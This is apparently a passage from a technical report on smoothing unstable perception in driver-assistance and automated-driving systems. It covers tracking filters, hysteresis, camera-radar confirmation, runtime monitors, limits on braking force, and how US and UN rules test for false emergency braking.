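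*Seg2Track++* (Mendonça, Barros and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by giving a missed detection less weight when something is hiding the object, and no weight when the object is completely hidden. On KITTI, a public set of street recordings, adding this filter alone raised detection accuracy slightly, from 79.0 to 79.3 for cars and from 60.9 to 61.5 for pedestrians. In the test of the full system, however, the score for linking each car to itself over time fell from 78.2 to 76.5. Mendonça and colleagues attribute this drop to the filter removing real tracks that the tracker then had to restart. A restarted track has no history, so a vehicle using this tracker would estimate the object's speed poorly for the first few frames.

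These calculations all treat each frame as independent evidence. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) makes the same assumption when it calculates how many frames a detector needs to find a person, which is 1.1 on average at a detection rate of 0.9. But frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and a detector that mistakes a shadow for a car in one frame will probably do so in the next, so three false detections in a row are much more common than the formula implies.

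### Keeping a memory of the object's class

For each object, a classifier outputs a probability for every class. If the software simply takes the most probable class in each frame, the labels can be "highly sporadic", as *Hierarchical Bayesian Noise Inference for Robust Real-time Probabilistic Object Classification* (2016) puts it. A class filter instead multiplies the new probabilities by those it already holds for the track, then rescales them to add up to one:

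$$P_t(c) \propto P_{t-1}(c) \times p_t(c)$$

Suppose the classifier gives a person pushing a bicycle these probabilities in three successive frames:

| Frame | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Other | Label from this frame alone | Filtered probability of pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Pedestrian | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Bicycle | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Pedestrian | 0.76 |

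The frame-by-frame label switches twice, while the filtered label doesn't change. In practice, the software adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) uses this logarithmic form to label animals in video.

The filter weights every frame equally, even blurred ones. It also becomes overconfident when successive frames are nearly identical. If a classifier gives "bicycle" 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.4 in ten such frames, the filter assigns "bicycle" a probability of 98%, although the ten frames contain little more information than one. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) warns of this effect. The system it describes also stops classifying an object once the confidence is high enough,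 which saves computing time but makes an early mistake permanent.

A filter that gradually forgets avoids the worst of this. *Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software* (2023) describes one that blends the old probabilities with the new in a fixed proportion:

$$P_t(c) = (1-K)\,P_{t-1}(c) + K\,p_t(c)$$

With $K$ at 0.2, a track that is 90% "pedestrian" takes four frames to change its label if the classifier switches to 90% "bicycle", so a misreading of one to three frames does not change it. The same paper suggests letting $K$ shrink towards zero for an object that has been in view for a long time, since objects rarely change class. This is sensible if the early labels were right, but an object is usually farthest away when it is first labelled, and the classifier is least reliable at that distance.

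A class filter can't recover a class that the classifier never rates as likely, and in the Tempe crash Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian. The more important safeguard is to keep an object's position and speed regardless of its label, which Uber's software didn't do. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* runs pedestrian and bicycle motion models side by side on the same object, so the label can change between the two without interrupting the track. It does the same for cars and large vehicles.

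Autoware's default settings limit this safeguard. The tracker's table of allowed matches sorts objects into three groups: unknown objects, four-wheeled and larger vehicles, and pedestrians with two-wheelers. A detection from one group cannot extend a track from another. Herzberg's labels switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", which would fall into three different groups. By default the tracker also leaves its speed estimates for unknown objects out of its output, so the planner doesn't receive them. Allowing matches between groups would let a track continue when the label changes group, but the tracker would then need stricter checks on position and speed to keep neighbouring objects apart.

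The software can pass all the class probabilities to the prediction step instead of a single label. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two nearly identical predictors, only one of which takes these probabilities as input. Each fed the same planner in nuPlan, a driving simulator built on recorded traffic. When the planner planned eight seconds ahead, the predictor that uses class probabilities led to a higher overall driving score (0.79 against 0.55) and lower average jerk (0.18 against 0.48 m/s³).

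Class probabilities are unlikely to have caused this gain, because nuPlan doesn't supply any. The predictor received them only during training on a different dataset. Shah and colleagues attribute the better driving to the predictor's more realistic estimates of its own uncertainty, which is plausible. But a baseline that assumed every road user would keep its present speed and direction scored 0.72, well above the ordinary predictor, so part of the gain reflects how badly the ordinary predictor did over eight seconds.

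### Separate thresholds for on and off

Even a well-filtered confidence can hover around a threshold. Hysteresis, with its separate thresholds for on and off, keeps the response from switching each time. In the table, the same five confidences go through a single threshold of 0.6 and through a pair, on at 0.7 and off at 0.4:

| Frame | Confidence | Single threshold | On/off pair |
|---|---|---|---|
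| 1 | 0.72 | On | On |
| 2 | 0.55 | Off | On |
| 3 | 0.68 | On | On |
| 4 | 0.45 | Off | On |
| 5 | 0.71 | On | On |

After the first activation, the single threshold switches four times, while the pair of thresholds never switches. Autoware's *Surround Obstacle Checker*, which keeps the car from moving off when something is close, applies the same idea to distance. It has a "pass" state and a "stop" state with different distance thresholds, and it also waits a set time before returning to "pass".

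Hysteresis prevents switching, but it doesn't prevent false activations and can prolong them. With the two thresholds, a false detection that reaches 0.72 once and then stays at 0.45 remains on indefinitely, while the single threshold would drop it after one frame. A real object that steadily scores 0.65 never switches on with the two thresholds. Hysteresis therefore works best on a score that combines several frames. *Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (2023) confirms a track when its probability of existence, which is such a score, exceeds an upper bound and deletes it when the probability falls below a lower one.

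*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest measured gain. Its software detects situations that call for social judgement, such as a stopped school bus or an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, and scores the safety of the car's behaviour ten times a second. It raises an alarm when the score falls to a lower threshold and cancels it only when the score climbs back to an upper one. In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving with no such situations, this hysteresis cut false alarms from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%, or from about 149 seconds to 18.

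Some of that reduction may have come from a stricter alarm threshold, which would also delay real alarms. The complete system, with hysteresis, still detected 99.8% of the risky events, on average 2.5 seconds before the start that the researchers had marked. The delay was therefore acceptable here, but an AEB system that has to act within a second or two has less time to spare.

A related technique, the deadband, treats very small values as zero. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) measures the distance to a licence plate from the size of its lettering. Small errors between frames make a parked car seem to approach, so the software ignores closing speeds below a set limit. In field tests, it warned only about plates that really were approaching. Ignoring such low speeds does little harm, since at 0.5 m/s, for example, a 10 m gap takes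 20 seconds to close. But a deadband does not remove large errors, such as a bounding box that jumps by half a metre.

### Confirmation by a second sensor

A camera and a radar fail for different reasons, so software can require both to detect an obstacle before the car brakes hard. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes such a system, tested on a real vehicle. The tracker confirms a radar object after three consecutive updates, which removes most false echoes, according to the paper. The software then uses the radar track to mark a region of the camera image and checks only that region for an obstacle. If it finds one and the time to collision is short, the car brakes. The radar filter keeps only objects within 25 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.8 seconds, so this design suits town speeds.

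Requiring the camera and radar to agree before the car brakes reduces false alarms but increases missed obstacles. Suppose that, in a given situation, the camera reports a false obstacle once in 1,000 times and the radar once in 100. If their errors are independent, both do so once in 100,000 times. But if the camera detects 95% of real obstacles and the radar 90%, both detect only 85.5%, so the share missed rises from 5% with the camera alone to 14.5%. Letting either sensor trigger the brakes has the opposite effect, with few misses and many false alarms.

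Camera and radar errors may not be independent. A bridge over a sunny road returns a strong, stationary radar echo and casts a dark shadow on the road near the same spot. If the camera network mistakes the shadow for an obstacle, the radar echo will seem to confirm the error.

When the sensors disagree, a fixed preference for one of them will sometimes be wrong. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) searched simulations for crashes caused by the choice of sensor. In one, a police car cut in from the right. Because the software considered only vehicles already in the car's own lane, it used the camera's estimate of the distance, which was too large, instead of the radar's accurate one. By the time it switched to the radar's estimate, the car could no longer slow down enough. Using the radar's estimate from the start would have prevented the collision.

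One design gives each sensor a degree of trust. Autoware lets developers set, for each source of detections, whether it may start a new track and whether the tracker should rely on its class, size or heading. BassamLab's *Existence Probability Fusion* describes a finer method, which splits each sensor's evidence between "exists", "does not exist" and "undecided", and moves more of it to "undecided" when the sensor's trust value is low. Suppose the camera's evidence is 0.8 "exists" and 0.2 "undecided", and a radar with low trust has 0.4 "does not exist" and 0.6 "undecided". Combining them gives 71% to "exists" and 12% to "does not exist". If the developer doubles the radar's trust, its evidence for "does not exist" rises to 0.8, and both outcomes get 44% from the same detections.

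*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends continuously adjusting how much weight the system gives each sensor while driving, using the disagreement between camera and radar to measure reliability. This would help when the camera image gradually degrades, as in fog. But disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and the paper notes that a corrupted sensor's confidence scores can stay high. The system still needs other evidence, such as whether each sensor's readings are consistent with its own recent ones, to decide which sensor to discount.

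### Planners that penalise a change of mind

A planner chooses among candidate paths by adding up costs for things like closeness to obstacles, discomfort and lost time. Designers can add a cost for departing from the last plan, which *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) calls the consistency cost.

Suppose two paths around a stopped van each have a cost of about 10, and perception noise moves each cost up or down by 0.3 in every cycle. Without a consistency cost, the planner may alternate between left and right. With a cost of 1 for switching, it keeps to its first choice, because noise can never make the other path's cost lower by more than 0.6. If a pedestrian steps out and adds 100 to the cost of the left-hand path, the planner switches at once. If the switching penalty is too large compared with the cost of danger, the car keeps to its path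 when it should leave it.

The penalty can also vary. *Risk-Aware Lane Selection on Highway with Dynamic Obstacles* (2021) raises it while the car is changing lanes and lowers it afterwards, which stops the car from turning back halfway. *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles* (2019), on unmanned boats, introduces such a penalty specifically to resist noisy obstacle estimates. It penalizes changes of speed and course separately, because under a single penalty a boat that had already changed speed could also change course with no further penalty.

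Planners built from neural networks can do the equivalent by feeding the previous plan back in, as in the momentum-aware planning of Song and colleagues. Its successor, *MomADv2* (2026), reduces the average gap between successive plans by a further 6.6%, partly by selecting which memories to use.

Selection matters because an old plan can be out of date. *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the original planner carried an outdated plan forward, drifted from the human driver's path after three seconds and overlapped another vehicle at six. This happened because the planner spreads a fixed total weight over its remembered plans, so it can prefer one to another but can't reject them all. The flaw does the most harm when the car brakes, stops or moves off again, because the remembered plans still contain the old speed.

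The StableDrive planner scales each remembered candidate by its score from the last cycle, then uses a small network to set how much of the whole memory to use, based on the current scene. The memory resets when the sequence of frames breaks. Remembering one previous step led to fewer collisions and better accuracy than remembering two or four.

StableDrive reduced the gap between plans by 10 to 11% at horizons of four to six seconds, and the collision rate by 13 to 27%, compared with a rerun of the original planner. In selected scenes with braking, stopping and restarting, it reduced the collision rate at six seconds by 24%. The abstract reports a 31% reduction in the average gap, but that is relative to the best previously published figure, and the rerun is the fairer comparison. These nuScenes figures, too, come from recorded drives and don't measure steering.

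Simpler rules can do a similar job for stopping. Autoware's stop planner keeps the obstacle that the car is stopping for, for a set time after it disappears from the perception output, "against the perception's detection instability". If a new obstacle appears meanwhile, the planner drops the old one. Once the car has almost stopped, the planner also ignores small changes in the stopping point, because noise in the obstacle's position could make the car creep forward. Both rules favour staying stopped, which is usually the safer error in a slow vehicle. On a motorway, the first rule would also prolong any phantom braking caused by a false obstacle.

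### Monitors for flicker and timing

The designs described so far smooth out unstable perception without reporting it. A runtime monitor checks the perception output while the car is driving and raises an alarm when the output breaks a rule.

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) includes a flicker monitor that raises an alarm when an object appears, vanishes and appears again within a short time. The rule took 18 lines of code, or 60 with its helper functions. The researchers checked 50 of its alarms by hand and found that all 50 pointed to a real error somewhere in the software, 48 of them to an error in the detector's output. The alarms are therefore trustworthy, but this check doesn't show how much flicker the rule misses. The rule also can't catch an object that the detector never finds, or a false detection that persists.

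Other monitors check more elaborate rules. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) provides a language for writing rules about time and place, and a tool that checks them on detectors and trackers in a driving simulator. A rule might be that a car detected with high confidence must still be detected 0.2 seconds later unless it was at the edge of the image. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes monitors that learn patterns from data, such as the usual size of a bounding box at each place in the image.

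Frame timing needs its own monitor, because irregular intervals between frames can produce false speed estimates, as probably happened before Tesla's October 2021 recall. The monitor has to check each interval, since the average frame rate can be normal even when the intervals vary. If frames arrive alternately 0.02 and 0.18 seconds apart, the average is exactly ten a second, but software that assumes 0.1 seconds between frames would estimate a steady closing speed of 10 m/s as 2 m/s and then 18 m/s.

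A check on perception delay needs a limit that suits the vehicle. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added delays to a network that steers a simulated car. With up to 0.1 seconds of added delay, the car completed 92 to 100% of its routes. With 0.2 seconds, it completed at most 8%, and at least 83% of runs ended in collisions. By default, Autoware's tracker issues a warning at a delay of 0.5 seconds and an error at 1.0. The two systems are too different for the figures to transfer directly, but a car could become unsafe well before that warning.

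The car's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. For a gap of a few frames, the tracker can predict the object's motion. Autoware keeps an unseen track for up to a second, and if the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² for that full second, the prediction will be 3 m too far away and 6 m/s too fast. For longer faults, a driver-assistance system can warn the driver and switch itself off. An automated driving system has no driver to take over, so it needs a stopping path that it planned while its perception still worked. A middle course is to slow gently, which reduced collisions in simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues.

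A monitor can also be a separate system that brakes on its own. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that such a monitor can't simultaneously be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent most crashes and tolerant enough not to interfere needlessly. It can be simple and sensitive if it never lets the car move, or simple and tolerant if it never brakes. Being both sensitive and tolerant takes sophisticated perception, which brings back the problem the monitor was meant to solve.

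The emergency-braking monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) checks the strip of road the car is about to use and, for most hazards, requires evidence from consecutive scans. When a vehicle ahead braked, the monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. When something crossed the car's path, it braked needlessly in 1.12% of the harmless trials, but it braked in only 26,276 of the 34,663 cases (76%) where a collision was avoidable. The paper argues that this balance is acceptable because the monitor is a last resort, and the main driving system should already have dealt with any crossing that stays visible for several scans.

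### The price of waiting

Waiting for three frames at 10 Hz takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 9 m. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 56 m to stop. If the detector first reports a stationary obstacle at 60 m, a car that brakes immediately stops with 4 m to spare, while one that waits 0.3 seconds hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h. A faster sensor shortens the wait, but its frames are more alike, so three of them provide less evidence. Waiting also doesn't filter out a false object that the detector reports in every frame, because the object passes every vote with the highest possible score. *MirrorGuard* (2026) demonstrates that a large mirror beside the road can create such an object by reflecting lidar pulses. On most of its simulated drives along a straight route, Autoware's standard tracker reported the reflection as a car.

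In that case, the fix has to be applied before the detector runs. MirrorGuard removes the reflected points from the lidar scan, and the tracker then reported no phantom car on any of the drives. On the researchers' real recordings, the filter made the detector miss 21 of the 3,296 real objects that it had found without the filter.

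## Limits on braking force, and tests for false activation

Some false detections, like the one a roadside mirror creates for lidar, pass every filter and trigger the brakes. Designers can still limit how hard and how long the car brakes. These limits also weaken braking for real hazards, because the software can't tell a false detection from a real one at that moment.

### What each limit saves and costs

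The speed a car loses is its deceleration multiplied by the braking time. Braking at 4 m/s² for half a second removes 2 m/s (7 km/h). Braking at 9 m/s², about the most a dry road allows, for two seconds removes 18 m/s (65 km/h). A car travelling at 108 km/h would slow to 101 km/h in the first case and 43 km/h in the second. A driver following at the same speed who brakes the same way 1.5 seconds later ends up 3 m closer in the first case and 27 m closer in the second.

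Many systems respond in stages, first with a warning, then partial braking, then full braking. If a false detection disappears during the warning, the driver only hears a beep. If it disappears after half a second of partial braking, the car slows by about 2 m/s.

Braking in stages lengthens a real emergency stop. From 20 m/s, a car that immediately brakes at 9 m/s² stops in about 22 m. If it brakes at 4 m/s² for the first half-second, it needs 27.5 m, and if it only warns the driver during that time, it needs 32 m. Partial braking thus avoids nearly half of the distance that waiting would add.

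A cap on jerk has a similar effect. At 5 m/s³, braking reaches only 2.5 m/s² after half a second, by which time the car has slowed by 0.6 m/s. But Uber used this limit at the time of the Tempe crash, and the car needed 10 m more to stop than it would have under the limit the company adopted afterwards.

The United Nations regulation originally required a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking when the car was approaching the vehicle ahead too fast to avoid a collision. If the system could not anticipate the collision that early, it had to warn as soon as it detected the danger. A false object that suddenly appears at short range falls under this exception, so the warning stage may do little to filter out flickering detections. *UN R152* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the industry bodies OICA and CLEPA support replacing the 0.8-second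 rule with a requirement to warn no later than the start of braking.

A fixed cap on how much speed AEB can remove is harder to reconcile with the law. The US standard, FMVSS 127, requires a car to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from any speed up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, so its AEB must be able to remove all 80 km/h. The original UN text allows an impact at up to 35 km/h when a car approaches a stationary one at 60 km/h, and never requires the system to remove more than 42 km/h. A car sold in the US therefore needs a conditional limit. For example, it could brake fully only for an object that two sensors have detected and the tracker has followed for some time, and brake gently when the detection is less certain.

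### How much a driver can correct

The driver can override AEB with the accelerator or, under UN rules, the indicator, but this takes time. Green (2000) reviewed earlier experiments in *"How Long Does It Take to Stop?"* and concluded that drivers need about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect the signal, 1.25 seconds when the car ahead unexpectedly shows its brake lights, and 1.5 seconds when something surprising enters their path.

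The 1.25-second reaction time applies to the driver behind. The driver of the braking car may need more than 1.5 seconds to respond, because few people have practised pressing the accelerator during an emergency stop. At 9 m/s², the car loses 13.5 m/s in 1.5 seconds, three-quarters of what it would lose in the full two seconds. A half-second event ends before the driver can respond.

This weakens the industry's usual answer to complaints, which is that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) describes a UN meeting at which OICA gave this answer after France raised a fatal crash in Paris and hundreds of reports to its market surveillance authority. OICA also questioned whether the AEB rules had much to do with the Paris crash, in which the car was travelling at 140 km/h in the city.

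An easy override can also prevent braking that is needed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026), Finnish investigators examined 75 fatal crashes involving cars with AEB. Driver input had prevented AEB from activating in eight of them, and AEB had started braking in only two. The sample excludes crashes that AEB prevented, so it doesn't measure the system's overall effectiveness, but eight of 75 is a substantial share.

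The UN text also allows a switch that turns AEB off, provided that using it takes two deliberate actions, it doesn't work above 10 km/h, and AEB comes back on when the car restarts. FMVSS 127 prohibits such a switch except in police vehicles and a few situations such as towing. An American owner whose car brakes for no reason would have to get it repaired.

### How safety engineers rate false braking

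Carmakers rate such hazards under ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers give each hazardous situation three ratings:

- **Severity**, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).
- **Exposure**, from E1 (very rare) to E4 (more than a tenth of driving time).
- **Controllability**, from C1 (at least 99% of people can avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% can). The people include other road users, such as the driver behind.

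The three numbers add up to a level of required rigour. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. In this illustration, both events happen on a motorway with a car close behind:

| False braking | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² for 2 s | S3 | E3 | C3 | ASIL C |
| 4 m/s² for 0.5 s | S1 | E3 | C1 | Quality management |

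The ratings are judgements, and a company that rated exposure E4 would get ASIL D for the first event. Without a cap on braking, every part that can request full braking must meet the strict level, including a neural network whose errors nobody can rule out by inspecting its code. A cap shifts that requirement to a small program in the brake controller, which rejects requests above the cap and which engineers can verify thoroughly.

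Controllability is difficult to prove. The standard's guidance accepts a trial in which all 20 drivers cope as enough for C2, the middle rating, which requires that at least 90% of drivers can cope. But if only 85% could cope, all 20 would still succeed 3.9% of the time, so the trial shows only that at least 85% can cope, with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, showing 90% takes 29 drivers without a failure, and showing 99% takes 299.

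ISO 26262 applies to faults such as Tesla's in October 2021, when communication between two chips broke down. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise while every component works as designed, such as a network mistaking a shadow for a car. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors, such as a low sun or a bridge at the top of a slope, and then change the design or restrict where the function operates. They also search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of yet, and test until the remaining risk meets a target set in advance. Flicker can come under either standard, depending on whether a fault or a limitation of the design causes it.

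### The American tests

FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false activation, which eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out in full. In both, the car travels straight ahead at 80 km/h in daylight:

- **Steel trench plate:** The car drives over a steel plate 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick, of the kind that covers holes in the road during construction. The plate may return a strong radar echo although the car can safely cross it.
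- **Pass-through:** The car drives between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 m apart. A car 1.9 m wide has 1.3 m to spare on each side, so the system has to place both obstacles correctly.

Testers run each scenario with and without the driver braking. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to what the driver's own braking would produce. A slowdown of 10 mph over three seconds, at the mild end of typical Tesla complaints, would pass, but one of 15 mph in two seconds would fail.

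The standard doesn't limit how long the false braking lasts or how much speed it removes. Each approach starts five seconds from the plate, which is 111 m at 80 km/h. A car braking from that speed at a steady 2.4 m/s² needs 103 m to stop, so in theory it could stop before the plate without exceeding the braking limit. Such a run might not count, since the tester has to hold the speed steady unless a collision warning sounds.

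The test conditions exclude much of what owners complained about. Testers may not drive towards or away from a low sun, in rain or fog, or under a bridge or an overhead sign. The road is straight, and nothing except the dummy cars may stand within 7.4 m of the car's path, so the tests don't cover oncoming trucks or signposts on bends.

NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024 and amended it that November. Cars built from 1 September 2029 must comply, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving these dates to September 2031 and September 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that cars from model year 2025 had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also requests data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. As of early December 2026, the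 proposal is open for comment and the 2029 date still applies.

The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A court challenge to the standard has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

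### The United Nations rule

UN Regulation 152 has no equivalent of the 0.25 g limit. Manufacturers must design the system to minimise warnings and to avoid braking "where the driver would not recognise an impending collision". They demonstrate this in an assessment of the car's electronics, using scenarios listed in an appendix.

GlobalAutoRegs records Japan's objection that the first list came from the rule for heavy vehicles on highways, and that nobody had checked whether it suited cars in towns. An amendment in force since September 2021 revised the list, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*. It now covers four situations: turning at a junction in front of an oncoming car that has stopped to turn, following a car that turns off, taking a tight bend with an object behind the guard rail, and changing lanes at roadworks. The manufacturer explains how its system handles each situation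 and supplies evidence, which can come from simulation, track tests or road driving. The testing body can ask for a demonstration.

These situations resemble ordinary false braking more than a steel plate does. For example, the object behind the guard rail sits where software that assumes a straight road would expect the lane to continue. But the evidence comes from the manufacturer, and the public seldom sees it.

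The UN set up a new working group on AEB in 2026, and its tasks include investigating whether false activation is avoidable in light vehicles. The group plans to have the new text ready for formal submission in September 2028. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of notes from the group's November meeting in Tokyo gives the same month for entry into force, followed by two to three years of transition. The two dates are unlikely to both be right, since a text submitted then would probably take effect later.

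### Why a few runs cannot find a rare fault

The track tests catch a system that always misreads a steel plate, but they can miss an intermittent fault. If a car brakes falsely on one pass in 100 over the plate, four runs have only a 4% chance of revealing the fault, and a 95% chance would take 299 runs. FMVSS 127 doesn't set a minimum number of runs.

Developers may also tune their systems to a fixed test. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), a Canadian representative reports that in tests beyond the official procedures, AEB performance varied with the colour of the pedestrian's clothes. It was best with blue trousers and a black shirt, which the standard test dummy wears. The finding concerns missed pedestrians, but a system could also learn to ignore only the particular steel plate used in a false-activation test.

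Driving on public roads covers more situations, but it takes a long distance to show that an event is rare. If false braking happens at an average rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $D$ kilometres without an event is $e^{-\lambda D}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 km, this chance must be no more than 5% at exactly that rate:

$$D = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = 3.0 \times 100{,}000 \approx 300{,}000\ \text{km}$$

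One event during testing raises the required distance to about 474,000 km. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same method to estimate that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they match human drivers on fatal crashes.

A carmaker can feasibly drive 300,000 km. At an average of 60 km/h, this takes 5,000 hours, or about a month for 20 cars driving eight hours a day. But the result applies only to the software the cars were running, and Tesla's faulty release of October 2021 came only weeks after the previous one. One event per 100,000 km is also still fairly common across a large fleet. If the 695,000 Teslas in the NHTSA inquiry each drove 15,000 km a year, they would have about 104,000 events annually, four times the total number of reports the inquiry gathered.

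### How the industry and regulators respond

Manufacturers can replay recorded drives through each new version, though a replay with evenly spaced frames misses timing faults. They can also run new software on customers' cars without letting it control them, as Tesla did before it removed radar. If the software would have braked hard but the driver kept going without incident, the activation was probably false. With 100,000 cars covering 40 km a day each, a company collects 300,000 km in under two hours. That covers only one season and one position of the sun, so the company must still collect data over months.

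Industry representatives also warn, reasonably, that stricter tests for real hazards may cause more false braking. To stop from 80 km/h at 8 m/s², a car needs 31 m, so it must start braking fully 1.4 seconds before it would hit the obstacle, based on the evidence it has by then. At higher test speeds, it must decide earlier.

When NHTSA proposed FMVSS 127 in 2023, it acknowledged that the standard's two tests for false activation set only a baseline and could not eliminate the problem. The agency relies on manufacturers to do more and on defect investigations to find the defects they miss, but those investigations can be slow, as the Honda inquiries were.

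A limit on braking force can shorten the test distance because fewer false activations end in a crash. Owners alleged 31 crashes in 1,294 complaints about emergency braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord, or 2.4%. If the same share of false activations ended in a crash and regulators accepted one such crash per 10 million km, the car could brake falsely at most once per 240,000 km. Demonstrating that rate would take about 720,000 km of driving without a false activation.

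For Tesla's milder slowdowns, NHTSA counted no crashes in 25,900 reports, so the same statistical method puts the share that end in a crash below about 0.012%. The limit would then be one event in roughly 1,200 km, and 3,500 km of driving would be enough to show that a car meets it. Both shares are rough because people are more likely to report braking that ends in a crash. Few drivers would put up with a car that braked for no reason every 1,200 km.
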